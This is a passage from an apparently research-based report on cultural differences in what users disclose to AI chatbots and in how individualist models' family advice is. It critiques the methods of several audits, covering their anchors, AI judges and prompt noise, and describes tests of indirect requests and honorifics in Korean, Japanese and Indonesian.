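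That last comparison is close to what the theory of fixed ties predicts, because a woman who lives with her in-laws can't easily escape their opinion of her. But only 31 participants lived in joint families, and well over a third of the women lived abroad. Sharmin and Ratna recruited through Facebook groups, wrote the questions in English and asked directly about judgment, which may have suggested the idea to some participants.

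People in individualist countries also value freedom from human judgment. The Western users surveyed by Amat-Lefort and colleagues rated it 4.10 out of 5 as a benefit. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27 per cent of American adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of those users, 39 per cent, or about one American adult in ten, had told it things they would not tell other people. One participant said, "AI is not people so it's easier."

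People can feel free from judgment with a chatbot and still worry about privacy. LGBTQ+ participants in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) felt that chatbots were more private than a person, but some would not tell one their sexual orientation or gender identity because they did not trust that their data was secure. When the problem involved someone else, they also worried about breaching that person's privacy.

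### Which explanation fits best?

If a chatbot's appeal is that it can't damage a user's reputation, the benefit should be greatest where people can't easily leave their social circle. The women in joint families fit this prediction, but Japan fits it less well. Schug and colleagues found much lower relational mobility there than in the United States, yet Japanese participants in the five-society survey were not the most open, and Scherr and colleagues found them relatively unenthusiastic about chatbots. The obvious next step is to measure relational mobility and disclosure to a chatbot together, which no study here did.

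A second possibility is that people confide in chatbots because they have less access to other help. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that health was among the most common subjects in India and Brazil, where doctors are scarcer than in rich countries. Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that Western users rated constant availability (4.26) and low cost (4.12) about as highly as freedom from judgment. But the people in their survey who used AI for emotional support tended to be better educated, of higher status and married or living with a partner, so they were unlikely to be the people with the fewest alternatives. Lack of access may explain why Indian users ask about symptoms, but not why Chinese users disclose more than Germans.

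Trust in the provider could explain the Chinese result, especially since so many participants used domestic products. To test this, researchers would need to ask the same people about a Chinese and an American assistant. A high trust rating alone would not show that trust led people to confide in a chatbot, because they may come to trust it after confiding in it without harm.

Changes in the models are a strong candidate explanation for the rise over time. Almost all the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy in such conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say their data can't separate the effect of model changes from that of users learning that more context brings better answers.

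Their data contain a hint that something changed for everyone at about the same time. If people learned only from their own experience, those who began in 2024 should have trailed those who began in 2022 or 2023. At the average pace of 13.7 points in 20 months, a year less of experience would mean a gap of about 8 points. The actual gap was 2.7 points, and the two groups' shares moved almost in parallel. The cause could have been a change to the model, a new feature such as memory, or advice about prompting that spread among users.

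Some of the Chinese lead may come from response style, and that part needs none of these explanations. Asking about friends as well as chatbots, and subtracting one rating from the other as the vignette survey did, would remove much of the effect of response style.

### Does reticence carry over to machines?

Chinese users disclosed more than Germans and Americans, though they should have disclosed less if reticence with people carried over to machines. The data therefore favour the other prediction, that people who are guarded with others will open up to a machine.

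Japanese surveys support the same view without relying on a comparison between countries. In June 2025, the advertising company Dentsu (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in Japan who used conversational AI at least weekly. Of these, 64.9 per cent said they could share their feelings with it, about the same as for a best friend (64.6) or their mother (62.7). Bernama's *Half Of Elderly Women In Japan Prefer AI Over Humans* (2026) reports that 47.8 per cent of women in their sixties and seventies would rather consult AI about a relationship problem, while 37.3 per cent would rather consult a person. In every other group by age and sex, more respondents preferred a person.

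The support is moderate at best. Only about a fifth of people in Japan used AI weekly at the time of the Dentsu survey, so the survey covered those most at ease with AI. *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) describes East Asians' warmer attitudes to chatbots as companions, which could produce the same pattern without any concern for reputation. The theory of fixed ties predicted that the gap between countries would close, but in the five-society survey it reversed. Differences in products, frequency of use or response style may explain why the gap did more than close.

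An assessor of the critics' claim therefore shouldn't assume that collectivist users will say too little for an assistant to help them. A more plausible danger is that worried users say plenty but change the facts. It is unclear whether they also protect their relatives' secrets, because none of these studies compared what people disclose about themselves with what they disclose about their families.

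### Survey, logs or experiment

The choice of method decides which of these things a company can find out.

| Method | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Each user's collectivism and worries, and what they would tell a friend, a relative or a chatbot | What they really typed; differences in how people use rating scales |
| Donated conversations | Real disclosure over months or years, including details about relatives | Deleted chats, topics people avoid, whether the details are true, and anyone unwilling to donate |
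| Experiment | Whether changing one thing, such as who seems to be listening, changes disclosure | Habits that take months to form, and troubles that people won't bring to a study |

A company with an existing product should start by combining the first two methods, asking the same users to answer the survey and donate recent conversations. It can then compare what people say they disclose with what they typed. It can also use the survey to ask what they have deleted or decided not to type. Coders should score how intimate each conversation is and whether it reveals something about another person, instead of using a category such as "expressing" that was designed for another purpose.

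Only an experiment can show whether people open up because the listener is a machine. Chin and colleagues cite a study by Lucas and colleagues in which people shared more with a virtual agent operated by a machine than with one operated by a human. A company could repeat that design in Indonesia and the United States, using the same assistant and telling a random half of the participants that a person was writing the replies. If reticence carries over to machines, the Indonesians should be about equally guarded in both conditions. If they hold back to protect their reputation, believing the replies are automatic should affect them more than it affects the Americans.

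The experiment could also test honesty, which logs and questionnaires can't verify. Participants would take a difficult quiz and see their score, and the assistant would later ask how it went. The researchers would know the true score, so they could count how many people in each country overstated it, and whether more did so after reading that the conversation would stay in the phone's history.

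## Audit the advice a model gives on family, marriage and authority

A user who describes a family quarrel fully and honestly may still get advice that suits a different kind of family. Barkin's tests in Indonesian suggested this, and researchers looking for firmer evidence have audited models in two ways. Some give a model a values survey that people have already answered and compare the answers. Others describe a personal dilemma, ask the model what to do, and score how individualist its advice is.

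Auditing a model with survey questions takes little work, because answers from people in about a hundred countries already exist for comparison. But few users ask an assistant to rate how justifiable divorce is when they want advice on whether to leave their husband, and a model that rates divorce as fully justifiable may still suggest counselling and a talk with both families. Someone judging a product should therefore give more weight to its advice than to its survey answers, provided that the advice is scored soundly.

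### Giving a model a values survey

The usual survey method comes from Tao, Viberg and colleagues' *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024). They tested five versions of OpenAI's GPT, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The questions cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, aims for the country, and the qualities children should learn at home.

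A statistical procedure reduces each country's ten average answers to two coordinates on a "cultural map". One axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put tolerance and personal choice first. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The same procedure gives each model a point, averaged over ten wordings of the prompt. Tao and colleagues measure bias as the straight-line distance between a model and a country. For example, a model at (3, 1) is √(4² + 3²) = 5 units from a country at (−1, −2). The GPT models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

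The map is a weak guide to family advice. None of its ten questions is about who should choose a spouse or look after ageing parents, and people in a tolerant, secular society can still expect a lot of their sons and daughters.

Answers may also depend on the language of the question. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT a set of psychological tests in Chinese and English. Its answers in Chinese were more interdependent, emphasizing the self's ties to others, and more holistic, emphasizing context. Lu and colleagues found similar shifts in ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

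Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute this. They object that the original study tested only two models, with 4 to 12 items per task. They ran four main experiments on eight newer models, with 30 to 60 items each, and found no overall effect of language in any experiment, although GPT was sensitive to language in two and ERNIE in one.

This reply doesn't settle the matter, because Lu and colleagues had not released their test items and Sun and Wang had to write their own. In one experiment, Sun and Wang also told the models, in both languages, to respond as an average Chinese person, which could have removed the difference they were looking for. Together, the two studies suggest that language changes some models' answers on some tasks, so an auditor can't assume an effect in either direction.

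A bilingual user could also get different health advice by writing in a different language. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models judged a friend's depression to be more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist when they received the same information in English rather than Chinese.

### Scoring advice on dilemmas

A dilemma audit from April 2026 tests advice directly. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten problems:

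- leaving a degree course that one's parents chose and paid for
- keeping a career after marriage, against the husband's wishes
- telling a manager that a decision is wrong
- accepting a match that the family has arranged
- leaving an unhappy marriage with young children
- taking a job abroad as the eldest child of ageing parents
- seeing a therapist when the family considers it shameful
- missing a religious event for a professional opportunity
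- questioning a doctor's prescription
- reporting a relative who is harming people outside the family

The imagined users came from Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, the United States and Japan. Jeripity Venkata used four conditions to separate the effect of language from that of a stated nationality.

| Condition | Language of the prompt | Does the prompt state the country? | Countries |
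|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | English | No | United States only |
| C2 | Local language | No | The other nine |
| C3 | Local language | Yes ("I am from India") | The other nine |
| C4 | English | Yes | The other nine |

Three models each answered 10 dilemmas under the American condition, giving 30 answers. For each of the other nine countries, the models answered 10 dilemmas under each of three conditions, giving another 810 answers, for a total of 840.

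Two AI models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, then acted as judges. They rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) through 3 (balanced) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the answer's score is the average of their ratings. Jeripity Venkata compared this score with an anchor, a number meant to express how individualist people in the country are on the same subject. To get it, he matched each dilemma with one question from the World Values Survey and rescaled the country's average answer to run from 1 to 5:

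Anchor = 1 + 4 × (average − lowest possible answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

Gap = advice score − anchor

A positive gap means the advice is more individualist than the anchor. In the paper's example, advice to an Indian wife about her career scores 3.9 and the anchor is 2.08, so the gap is +1.82.

The average gap over all 840 answers was +0.76. It was larger for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) than for Gemini (+0.46). Nigeria had the largest gap of any country (+1.85), and India's was +0.82. Japan's was negative (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to the models' reliance on an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded.

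The gaps were largest for questions about a wife's career and an arranged marriage, both at about +1.8. The exception was whether to challenge a manager, where the gap was −0.26, so the models appeared more deferential than the people they were advising.

Stating a country usually made the advice more collectivist. In the local-language prompts, adding "I am from Mexico" lowered the average score from 4.05 to 3.52, where lower scores are more collectivist, though adding "I am from Brazil" raised it from 4.10 to 4.27. Language had a smaller effect, which differed between models. When the prompt stated the country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice showed no detectable difference between languages.

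The three companies have since replaced all these models. By December 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 and Google offered Gemini 4, so the numbers may not hold for the current products.

### How much the gap can show

The paper's tables let readers separate the advice scores from the anchors. Some of the results below differ by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Country | Average advice score | Average anchor | Gap |
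|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The advice to Indians scored 3.04, almost exactly balanced and more than a point below the advice to Americans. The models therefore did adapt to Indian users, but their advice was still more individualist than the Indian anchor. The advice to Americans was also more individualist than the American anchor, by 0.65 points. If the anchors are right, the models lean further towards individualism than people in either country, and the mismatch is only 0.17 points larger for Indians.

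The anchors are questionable, though, because a single survey question is a poor measure of what people think about a family dilemma. For example, the audit uses the importance of religion as the anchor for views on seeing a therapist, but a devout person may support therapy.

The audit also seems to use the wrong questions. It identifies five questions by number, but in the World Values Survey's questionnaire, four of those numbers belong to questions on different subjects from the ones the audit gives.

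| Dilemmas | Subject according to the audit | What the question with that number asks |
|---|---|---|
| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Divorce (Q45) | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Wife's career | Gender roles (Q75) | Confidence in universities |
| Degree course, manager, doctor | Authority (Q71) | Confidence in the government |
| Job abroad, reporting a relative | Obedience (Q31) | Whether men make better business executives than women |
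| Therapist, religious event | Religion (Q6) | Importance of religion |

The numbers could be typing errors, but the anchors are evidence against that. Those labelled "divorce" put Germany (2.35) slightly below India (2.39), which would be very odd for attitudes to divorce. They also put Japan at 5.00, the most individualist value possible. In World Values Survey (2023) data, 81 per cent of Japanese respondents thought greater respect for authority would be a bad thing, so a very high anchor makes sense if the question was about authority.

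Even that answer shouldn't give exactly 5.00, because only a unanimous country can reach 5. By the audit's own formula, the Japanese average is 4.59. Similarly, World Values Survey (2024) data for the United States give an average of 2.92 out of 4 on confidence in the government, which converts to 3.56, while the audit lists 4.10. The audit may have stretched the anchors so that the most extreme countries define the ends of the scale. If so, the gap is a judge's rating of a text minus a country's position relative to other countries, and +0.76 doesn't measure how far advice departs from local opinion.

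The paper's example also uses an inconsistent anchor. It gives 2.08 for Indian views on a wife's career, but the full list of anchors gives 1.00, and 2.08 appears elsewhere in the paper as India's overall score. With an anchor of 1.00, the same advice would have a gap of +2.90. The published result for India matches the full list.

Japan's negative gap is especially fragile because four of its ten anchors are at 5.00, so no advice on those dilemmas could have produced a positive gap. Even with this negative gap, the advice to Japanese users was on the individualist side of the judges' scale.

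The workplace is still an exception, but a weaker one. Adding the gap of −0.26 to the average anchor for the workplace dilemma (3.37) gives an advice score of about 3.1, which is close to balanced. The same calculation gives about 4.3 for a wife's career, 4.2 for an arranged marriage and 3.9 for an unhappy one. The models therefore advised more caution at work than in marriage, but the comparison with confidence in the government can't show that they were more deferential than local people would want.

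The Nigerian result is also flawed because Nigeria's "local language" is English, so the prompt in condition C2 contained no sign that the user was Nigerian. Those 30 answers, a third of the Nigerian total, reflect the advice the models give an unidentified English speaker. Leaving them out lowers the gap from +1.85 to about +1.72, so this flaw matters less than the anchors.

The judges' ratings are less reliable than the two decimal places suggest. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.575, so they shared about a third of their variation (0.575² = 0.33). That may be enough to compare averages over dozens of answers, but it is too little to rank individual replies. Even a higher correlation wouldn't rule out a shared bias. If both judges rated everything half a point too high, the correlation would be the same, and half a point of the average gap would come from the judging.

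The judges also knew which country each user came from and could have adjusted their ratings accordingly. The flawed Nigerian condition provides a check on this because its 30 prompts were identical to the 30 American ones. The answers scored 4.17 and 4.23, so telling the judges the country seems to have made little difference, at least for Nigeria.

How Jeripity Venkata wrote the dilemmas may matter more. Most of the narrators plainly want the individualist option, although he intended the dilemmas to be balanced. The student feels suffocated by the degree course, the wife doesn't want to give up her career, and the person considering therapy has a doctor's recommendation. Even a sympathetic aunt in Lagos might support all three. No narrator wants to stay near her parents while ambitious friends tell her to leave, so the audit can't distinguish a preference for individualism from a habit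 of backing whatever the user already wants.

These models gave clearly individualist advice on marriage when the narrator leaned that way, and usually moved towards the family's side when the user named a country. The audit doesn't show how far either answer was from what local people would advise, and whether advice should match the national average is a separate question.

### Measurement noise

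A model's answer can also change when a question is repeated or slightly reworded. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (August 2026), Nguyen and Ahmad examined how much this affects survey audits. They put Tao and colleagues' ten questions to 12 models. Each model answered one version of the prompt ten times, to measure random variation, and then 30 versions that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent ("an average person", "a typical individual").

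For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

Ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over rewordings) / spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from their average. Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.3 over repeated runs and by 0.6 over rewordings, while the models' average answers differ by 0.75. The ratio is (0.3 + 0.6) / 0.75 = 1.2. Because it is above 1, the noise in this model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models, so one round of questions can't reliably show how it differs from the others.

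When the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B rated happiness on a four-point scale in the study, its ratio was (0.48 + 0.26) / 0.59, or about 1.25. The ratio was above 1 in 49 (42 per cent) of the 117 cases with enough answers to calculate it. A bigger model wasn't necessarily steadier. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's was above 1 on only two.

The 42 per cent is on the high side because Nguyen and Ahmad chose a cautious formula. If the two sources of noise are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. In the invented example, this gives √(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.67, which lowers the ratio to 0.89, so the same model would pass.

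Changing only the tone of a prompt could move a model a long way on the map. Neutral prompts told the model only that it was a person responding to a survey question. Friendly prompts invited it to share its honest thoughts, and "combative" ones told it to answer directly and decisively. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B, a French model, by 2.41 map units, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer on how justifiable homosexuality is in 25 of 29 rewordings. Most of these changes were probably small, since its answers had a standard deviation of only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

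These results don't refute the finding that models lean towards Western values. The ratio compares noise with the differences between models, so it can be high even when all the models agree. If 12 models all rated abortion between 8 and 9 out of 10, one couldn't say which was most permissive, but all would clearly be permissive. Ten of the models gave enough answers to be placed on the map, and all ten were on the self-expressive side.

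Llama3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model developed for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. An auditor who dropped these questions would lose some of the ones on which societies differ most.

The dilemma audit did not measure this kind of noise. It used one English wording of each dilemma and a setting that minimizes random variation. Noise is unlikely to explain the high average score for advice on marriage, which is based on many answers, but it could more easily explain the 0.14-point effects of language.

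### Models made in China

Nguyen and Ahmad's map includes four models from Chinese companies: three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Yi-6B from 01.AI. All four were on the self-expressive side, with scores between 1.81 and 3.38 on that axis. They were further from the survival end than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.28), but not as far as GPT-4o (3.66).

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found something similar with Hofstede's questionnaire. They tested each model in English and Chinese, with prompts that named no country, the United States or China. In all six combinations, the answers of DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, both made in China, were closer to the published American scores than to the Chinese ones. The closest match to the Chinese scores came from GPT-4.1, an American model, when prompted in Chinese.

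This second result needs caution because Luther and Brown compared new scores with published ones, and the distance between them depends on the arbitrary constants in Hofstede's formulas. Comparisons between models are safer because the same constants applied to all of them. Individualism is only one of the six dimensions in the total distance, so a model could score close to the United States without giving individualist advice.

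If the finding holds, it weakens the label "Western-designed" as an explanation. The critics base their argument on where the companies are, but a model from a non-Western company can also give answers that lean towards Western values. Chinese developers may use much of the same English text from the internet, or train their models partly on the output of American ones. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text is the main cause, citing AceGPT-7B, which had extra training in Arabic but still wasn't placed near Arab countries. However, AceGPT-7B couldn't be placed at all because it refused to answer some of the questions, so it is poor evidence against that explanation. All the questions were in English, and the Chinese models' positions might change if the questions were asked in Chinese.

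The maker's nationality is therefore a poor substitute for an audit when choosing a product. A hospital in Jakarta that replaced ChatGPT with a Chinese assistant to get less individualist advice might not get it. The hospital also couldn't rely on these studies to predict the advice, because the models on the map are small, downloadable ones and neither study included a request for help with a family problem. The label is still accurate for the company, and perhaps for its accounts and consent screens, but the hospital would have to test whether it describes the advice.

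### Steps of a sound audit

A company that wants to know whether its assistant gives Indonesian users unsuitable family advice could proceed as follows.

1. **Collect local dilemmas.** Ask Indonesian users, with their consent, for the kinds of problems they bring to the assistant, and rewrite them to protect the people involved. Logs can help too. Huang, Durmus and colleagues, in *Values in the Wild*, used a privacy-preserving method to identify 3,307 values in Claude's replies across hundreds of thousands of real conversations.

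2. **Write each dilemma in both directions.** In one version, the user wants to take the job abroad and her parents want her to stay. In the other, she wants to stay and her friends urge her to go. An assistant that supports her both times is following the user's wishes, while one that recommends the job both times is favouring individualism.

3. **Test the product people use.** Put the questions to the current app with its default settings, because a model reached through a developer's connection may lack the app's instructions and memory. Native speakers should write the prompts. Include messages that don't mention a country, and record the exact version of the model.

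4. **Measure the noise.** Use several wordings of each dilemma, run each more than once, and report the spread and any refusals. Extra runs can't make up for having too few dilemmas. If gaps vary between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 10 dilemmas has a standard error of about 0.32 (1 / √10), and the average over 40 has one of about 0.16.

5. **Have local people score the advice.** At least two should rate each answer without knowing which model wrote it or which country the user named. AI judges can take over some of the work once their ratings match those of the human raters closely enough, in level as well as in rank order.

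6. **Ask local people what they would advise.** They should answer the same dilemmas on the same scale, which avoids borrowing an anchor from a question about something else. Their own collectivism scores, age and sex should be recorded too, because a daughter and her father may want very different advice.

7. **Repeat everything with American users.** Suppose that Indonesians would give advice scoring 2.8 and the assistant's advice scores 3.9, a gap of 1.1. If the American figures are 3.6 and 4.2, the gap there is 0.6. In this invented example, only 0.5 points of the Indonesian gap are an extra mismatch for Indonesians, and the assistant is too individualist for both groups.

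8. **Run the audit again after each change of model.** Keep some dilemmas unpublished, so that developers can't train the next version to pass them.

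## Test whether users and the system understand each other

Advice that suits a family is little use if the assistant misunderstood the user's request or worded its reply in a way that offended her. In *Culture is Everywhere*, Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that people whose way of communicating differs from a model's training data have to rephrase things until the model responds properly, a burden the paper calls a "cultural prompt engineering tax". The idea is plausible, but Oh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have barely measured how interaction styles affect performance.

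### Hints, refusals and honorifics

In indirect speech, the speaker doesn't state what she wants, so the listener has to infer it. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of directness that linguists developed for comparing languages. "Open the window" is direct. "Can you open the window?" is indirect, but so conventional that hardly anyone takes it as a question about ability. "I wish we had some fresh air" is a strong hint, and "The air feels stuffy" is a mild one.

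Kim and colleagues built a test called READI from 45 English and 57 Korean items. Each shows a model a picture and an indirect remark, with four possible meanings to choose from. These are the average scores of eight models:

| Type of remark | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional request | 80% | 77% |
| Strong hint | 85% | 58% |
| Mild hint | 45% | 50% |

The models had trouble with mild hints in both languages, but with strong hints only in Korean. Much of the Korean difficulty came from small models. Qwen3 scored 76 per cent in English and 52 in Korean, while Gemini 3 scored 93 and 88, and GPT-5.2 scored 82 and 78. With so few items, gaps of four or five points could easily be chance. The Korean items were also not translations of the English ones, so they may have been harder.

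Gemini 3 still got about 80 per cent right in each language when the researchers swapped in a picture from another item, so it could often work out the answer from the remark and the four answer options. Chatbot users don't supply options when they type a hint, so real hints may be harder to recognise than those in the test.

People also use indirect speech to refuse without making anyone lose face. Suppose an assistant suggests that a user confront her brother about his debts, and she types "I'll think about it". If she means no and the assistant goes on to draft what she could say to him, it has misunderstood her, and she may be too polite to say so.

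Honorifics are words and verb forms that show the speaker's standing relative to the listener or the person being discussed. Oh and colleagues quote a Korean user who wrote to ChatGPT informally and felt "a bit offended" when it replied in the same style. The user had thought of it as an assistant, and a Korean speaker may use informal speech to a subordinate without expecting it back. A model that copies the user's tone can therefore come across as rude.

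Japanese honorifics and verbs also carry information about the in-group. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a test that includes choosing between *ageru* and *kureru*, which both mean "give". Speakers use *kureru* when someone gives something to them or their in-group. Since Japanese sentences often omit the subject, a model that misses this distinction may confuse who gave money to whom. The test also covers indirect refusals, where some of the wrong answers are grammatical but too blunt.

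Kim and colleagues cite research arguing that politeness in Japanese and Korean depends more on rank and age than on leaving the listener free to say no, so a direct request can be polite if it has the right honorific form. An assessor who changes directness and politeness at the same time won't know which one caused a failure.

Models can also follow a convention more fully when instructed than they do by default. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), GPT-4.5 translated American emails containing requests, refusals and disagreements into Japanese. As the instructions became more specific, four of the six kinds of wording that the researchers counted moved steadily closer to Japanese practice.

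### High-context and low-context communication

The American anthropologist Edward T. Hall distinguished styles of communication by how much people leave to context. In high-context communication, listeners get much of the meaning from the setting and the relationship, while in low-context communication most of it is in the words. For example, "The kitchen light is still broken" is a high-context reproach when said to a brother who promised to fix it.

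Later researchers used the distinction to rank whole countries, typically placing East Asian countries at the high-context end. Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon (2011), in *Beyond Culture or Beyond Control?*, reviewed the studies that used these rankings and concluded that most relied on inadequate evidence. They found the results mixed and often contradictory, and so judged the rankings "flawed or, at best, very limited".

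This criticism applies to the rankings, but people may still differ in how much they leave unsaid. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which German participants preferred a robot to disagree explicitly, while Chinese participants preferred it to disagree implicitly. Still, an assessor can't infer from Indonesia's ranking that its users will hint to a chatbot. They might hint to an uncle but give a machine direct orders, because a machine can't lose face.

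### What people want from the exchange

How people phrase requests to an assistant may depend on how they see it. Someone who sees it as a tool has little reason to be tactful, while someone who wants a relationship with it may use the same manners she uses with people. The following studies compared what people want from AI, but none tested whether this affects how they phrase requests.

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led study, surveyed 116 Chinese, 127 European American and 105 African American adults. Each participant read about one of six imagined future AI systems, such as a home manager or a teaching aid, and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control it and to feel connected with it. Participants also chose nine times between a more passive and a more active AI, for example one without feelings or one with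 them. Ge and colleagues call the active qualities "capacities to influence".

| Preference | Chinese | European American | African American | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over AI (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 5% |
| Connection with AI (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 17% |
| Active rather than passive AI (1 to 2) | 1.68 | 1.24 | 1.36 | 33% |

Chinese participants still wanted control and rated it about as important as connection. European Americans rated control 1.6 points higher than connection. Chinese participants gave the highest ratings of any group for connection and the lowest for control, so a general habit of choosing high numbers can't explain this pattern.

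The nine choices produced the largest differences. For example, 82 per cent of Chinese participants preferred an AI with feelings, compared with 44 per cent of African Americans and 24 per cent of European Americans. African Americans also valued connection more than European Americans did, so a single American average would hide a difference between two groups of a company's customers.

The differences remained after Ge and colleagues accounted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. However, they discarded a third of the Chinese responses for failing attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European American ones. They attribute the results to whether people see themselves as independent of their surroundings or connected to them, but they tested that idea on a separate sample, so the survey can't show that the more interdependent individuals were the ones who wanted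 connection. They also asked about ideal future systems, none of which was a general chatbot.

Setionago summarises two studies of chatbots by Folk, Wu and Heine. In the first, 675 students of East Asian or European descent at a Canadian university rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a friend or a stranger. Both groups much preferred the friend. The gap between friend and chatbot was 1.60 standard deviations for students of East Asian descent and 2.85 for those of European descent.

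The students then read a text conversation that ended with one person feeling emotionally connected to the other party. Half the students, chosen at random, were told that the other party was a chatbot, and the rest were told it was human. Students approved more of the human version, but this preference was weaker among East Asian students (0.88 standard deviations, against 1.26 among the others). The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included students they had excluded for misidentifying the other party. A similar difference in how unnerved the students felt remained significant.

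Folk and colleagues suspected that East Asians are more inclined to attribute human qualities to technology. Their full anthropomorphism scale did not explain the first study's results. One question from it, about whether robots are conscious, accounted for roughly a tenth of the difference in expected enjoyment, but they picked that question after seeing the data.

The second study is stronger evidence because Folk and colleagues registered their plan in advance and used a new scale with 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. This time, anthropomorphism explained the differences in attitude, and exposure to technology did not fully account for them. However, people who already like chatbots may come to see them as more human, and all the conversations were hypothetical.

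Liu and colleagues analysed 753,807 American tweets and 199,089 posts on China's Weibo about assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Xiao Ai, dating from 2017 to early 2023. Among the posts that their software could assign to a topic, 44.2 per cent of the American ones concerned tasks such as setting alarms, compared with 10.9 per cent of the Chinese ones. Social exchanges, such as joking or flirting with the assistant, made up 3.7 per cent of the American posts and 16.8 per cent of the Chinese ones. These results fit the surveys, although people may be more likely to post a funny conversation than a routine one.

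The study's attitude scores are harder to trust. They measure how closely words for assistants are associated with words for warmth, competence and positive emotion, on a scale from −2 to 2. Overall, American posts scored higher than Chinese posts on warmth (0.90 against 0.22) and competence (1.23 against −0.07), and lower on positive emotion (0.02 against 0.27). But when Liu and colleagues divided the assistants into types, every type had a negative competence score in the American posts. An overall score of 1.23 is hard to reconcile with that, so I would not base a design decision on it.

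### Signs of trouble in use

These preferences don't show that anyone has difficulty using a product. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) provides the best experimental evidence of a disadvantage to users. In the study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

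The suggestions raised the similarity between Indian and American texts by 0.44 standard deviations. To see whose writing had changed, the researchers compared people who had suggestions with people from the other country who didn't. With suggestions, Indians' writing moved towards Americans' unassisted style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing moved towards Indians' by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and the study didn't test whether one was reliably larger than the other.

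The email is the most relevant task here because it involves addressing a superior. A program trained to tell which country an email came from was right for 82.9 per cent of emails written without suggestions and 60 per cent of those written with them. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55 per cent of the emails written with suggestions, so the program could detect almost no difference between countries in those emails. Agarwal and colleagues worry that a more American tone could cause conflict with Indian bosses, but they did not have any bosses read the emails.

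They also conclude that the suggestions suited Indians less well, because Indians modified at least one in 63.5 per cent of tasks, against 59.4 per cent for Americans. That conclusion is unreliable because they repeatedly resampled the same tasks and then treated the 100 resamples for each country as independent observations, which makes a small difference look very certain. With the actual number of tasks, a gap of four points could easily be chance. The suggestions shortened the average task by 35 per cent for Indians and 30 per cent for Americans.

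Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) describes more obvious problems reported by users. Of the respondents whose main language wasn't English, 89.5 per cent said they switched to another language when using AI, usually English, mainly because they expected better answers. Among all respondents, 63 per cent said that AI had violated their cultural norms at least once.

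Cohere sells language models, so it benefits if customers think cultural awareness is a problem worth paying to solve. It recruited only 81 survey respondents, through social media and research contacts, and half worked in technology or engineering. The 89.5 per cent represents about 60 people, many of whom may use English at work anyway. One complaint about formality came from a German, so the problem isn't limited to collectivist societies. The survey is useful for finding problems to test for, but it can't show how common they are.

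### The paired-phrasing test

An assessor can test understanding by sending the same request twice in the user's language, once as a hint and once directly. Suppose an Indonesian user wants to turn down her uncle without offending him. The hint is:

> Paman saya mau pinjam uang lagi. Beliau selalu baik kepada keluarga kami, tapi bulan ini saya harus membayar uang sekolah anak saya.

This means "My uncle wants to borrow money again. He has always been good to our family, but this month I have to pay my child's school fees." The direct version adds one sentence, *Tolong bantu saya menulis pesan untuk menolak permintaan beliau* ("Please help me write a message refusing his request"). The rest is identical, including *beliau*, a respectful word for "he", so any difference in the replies comes from the added sentence or from random variation.

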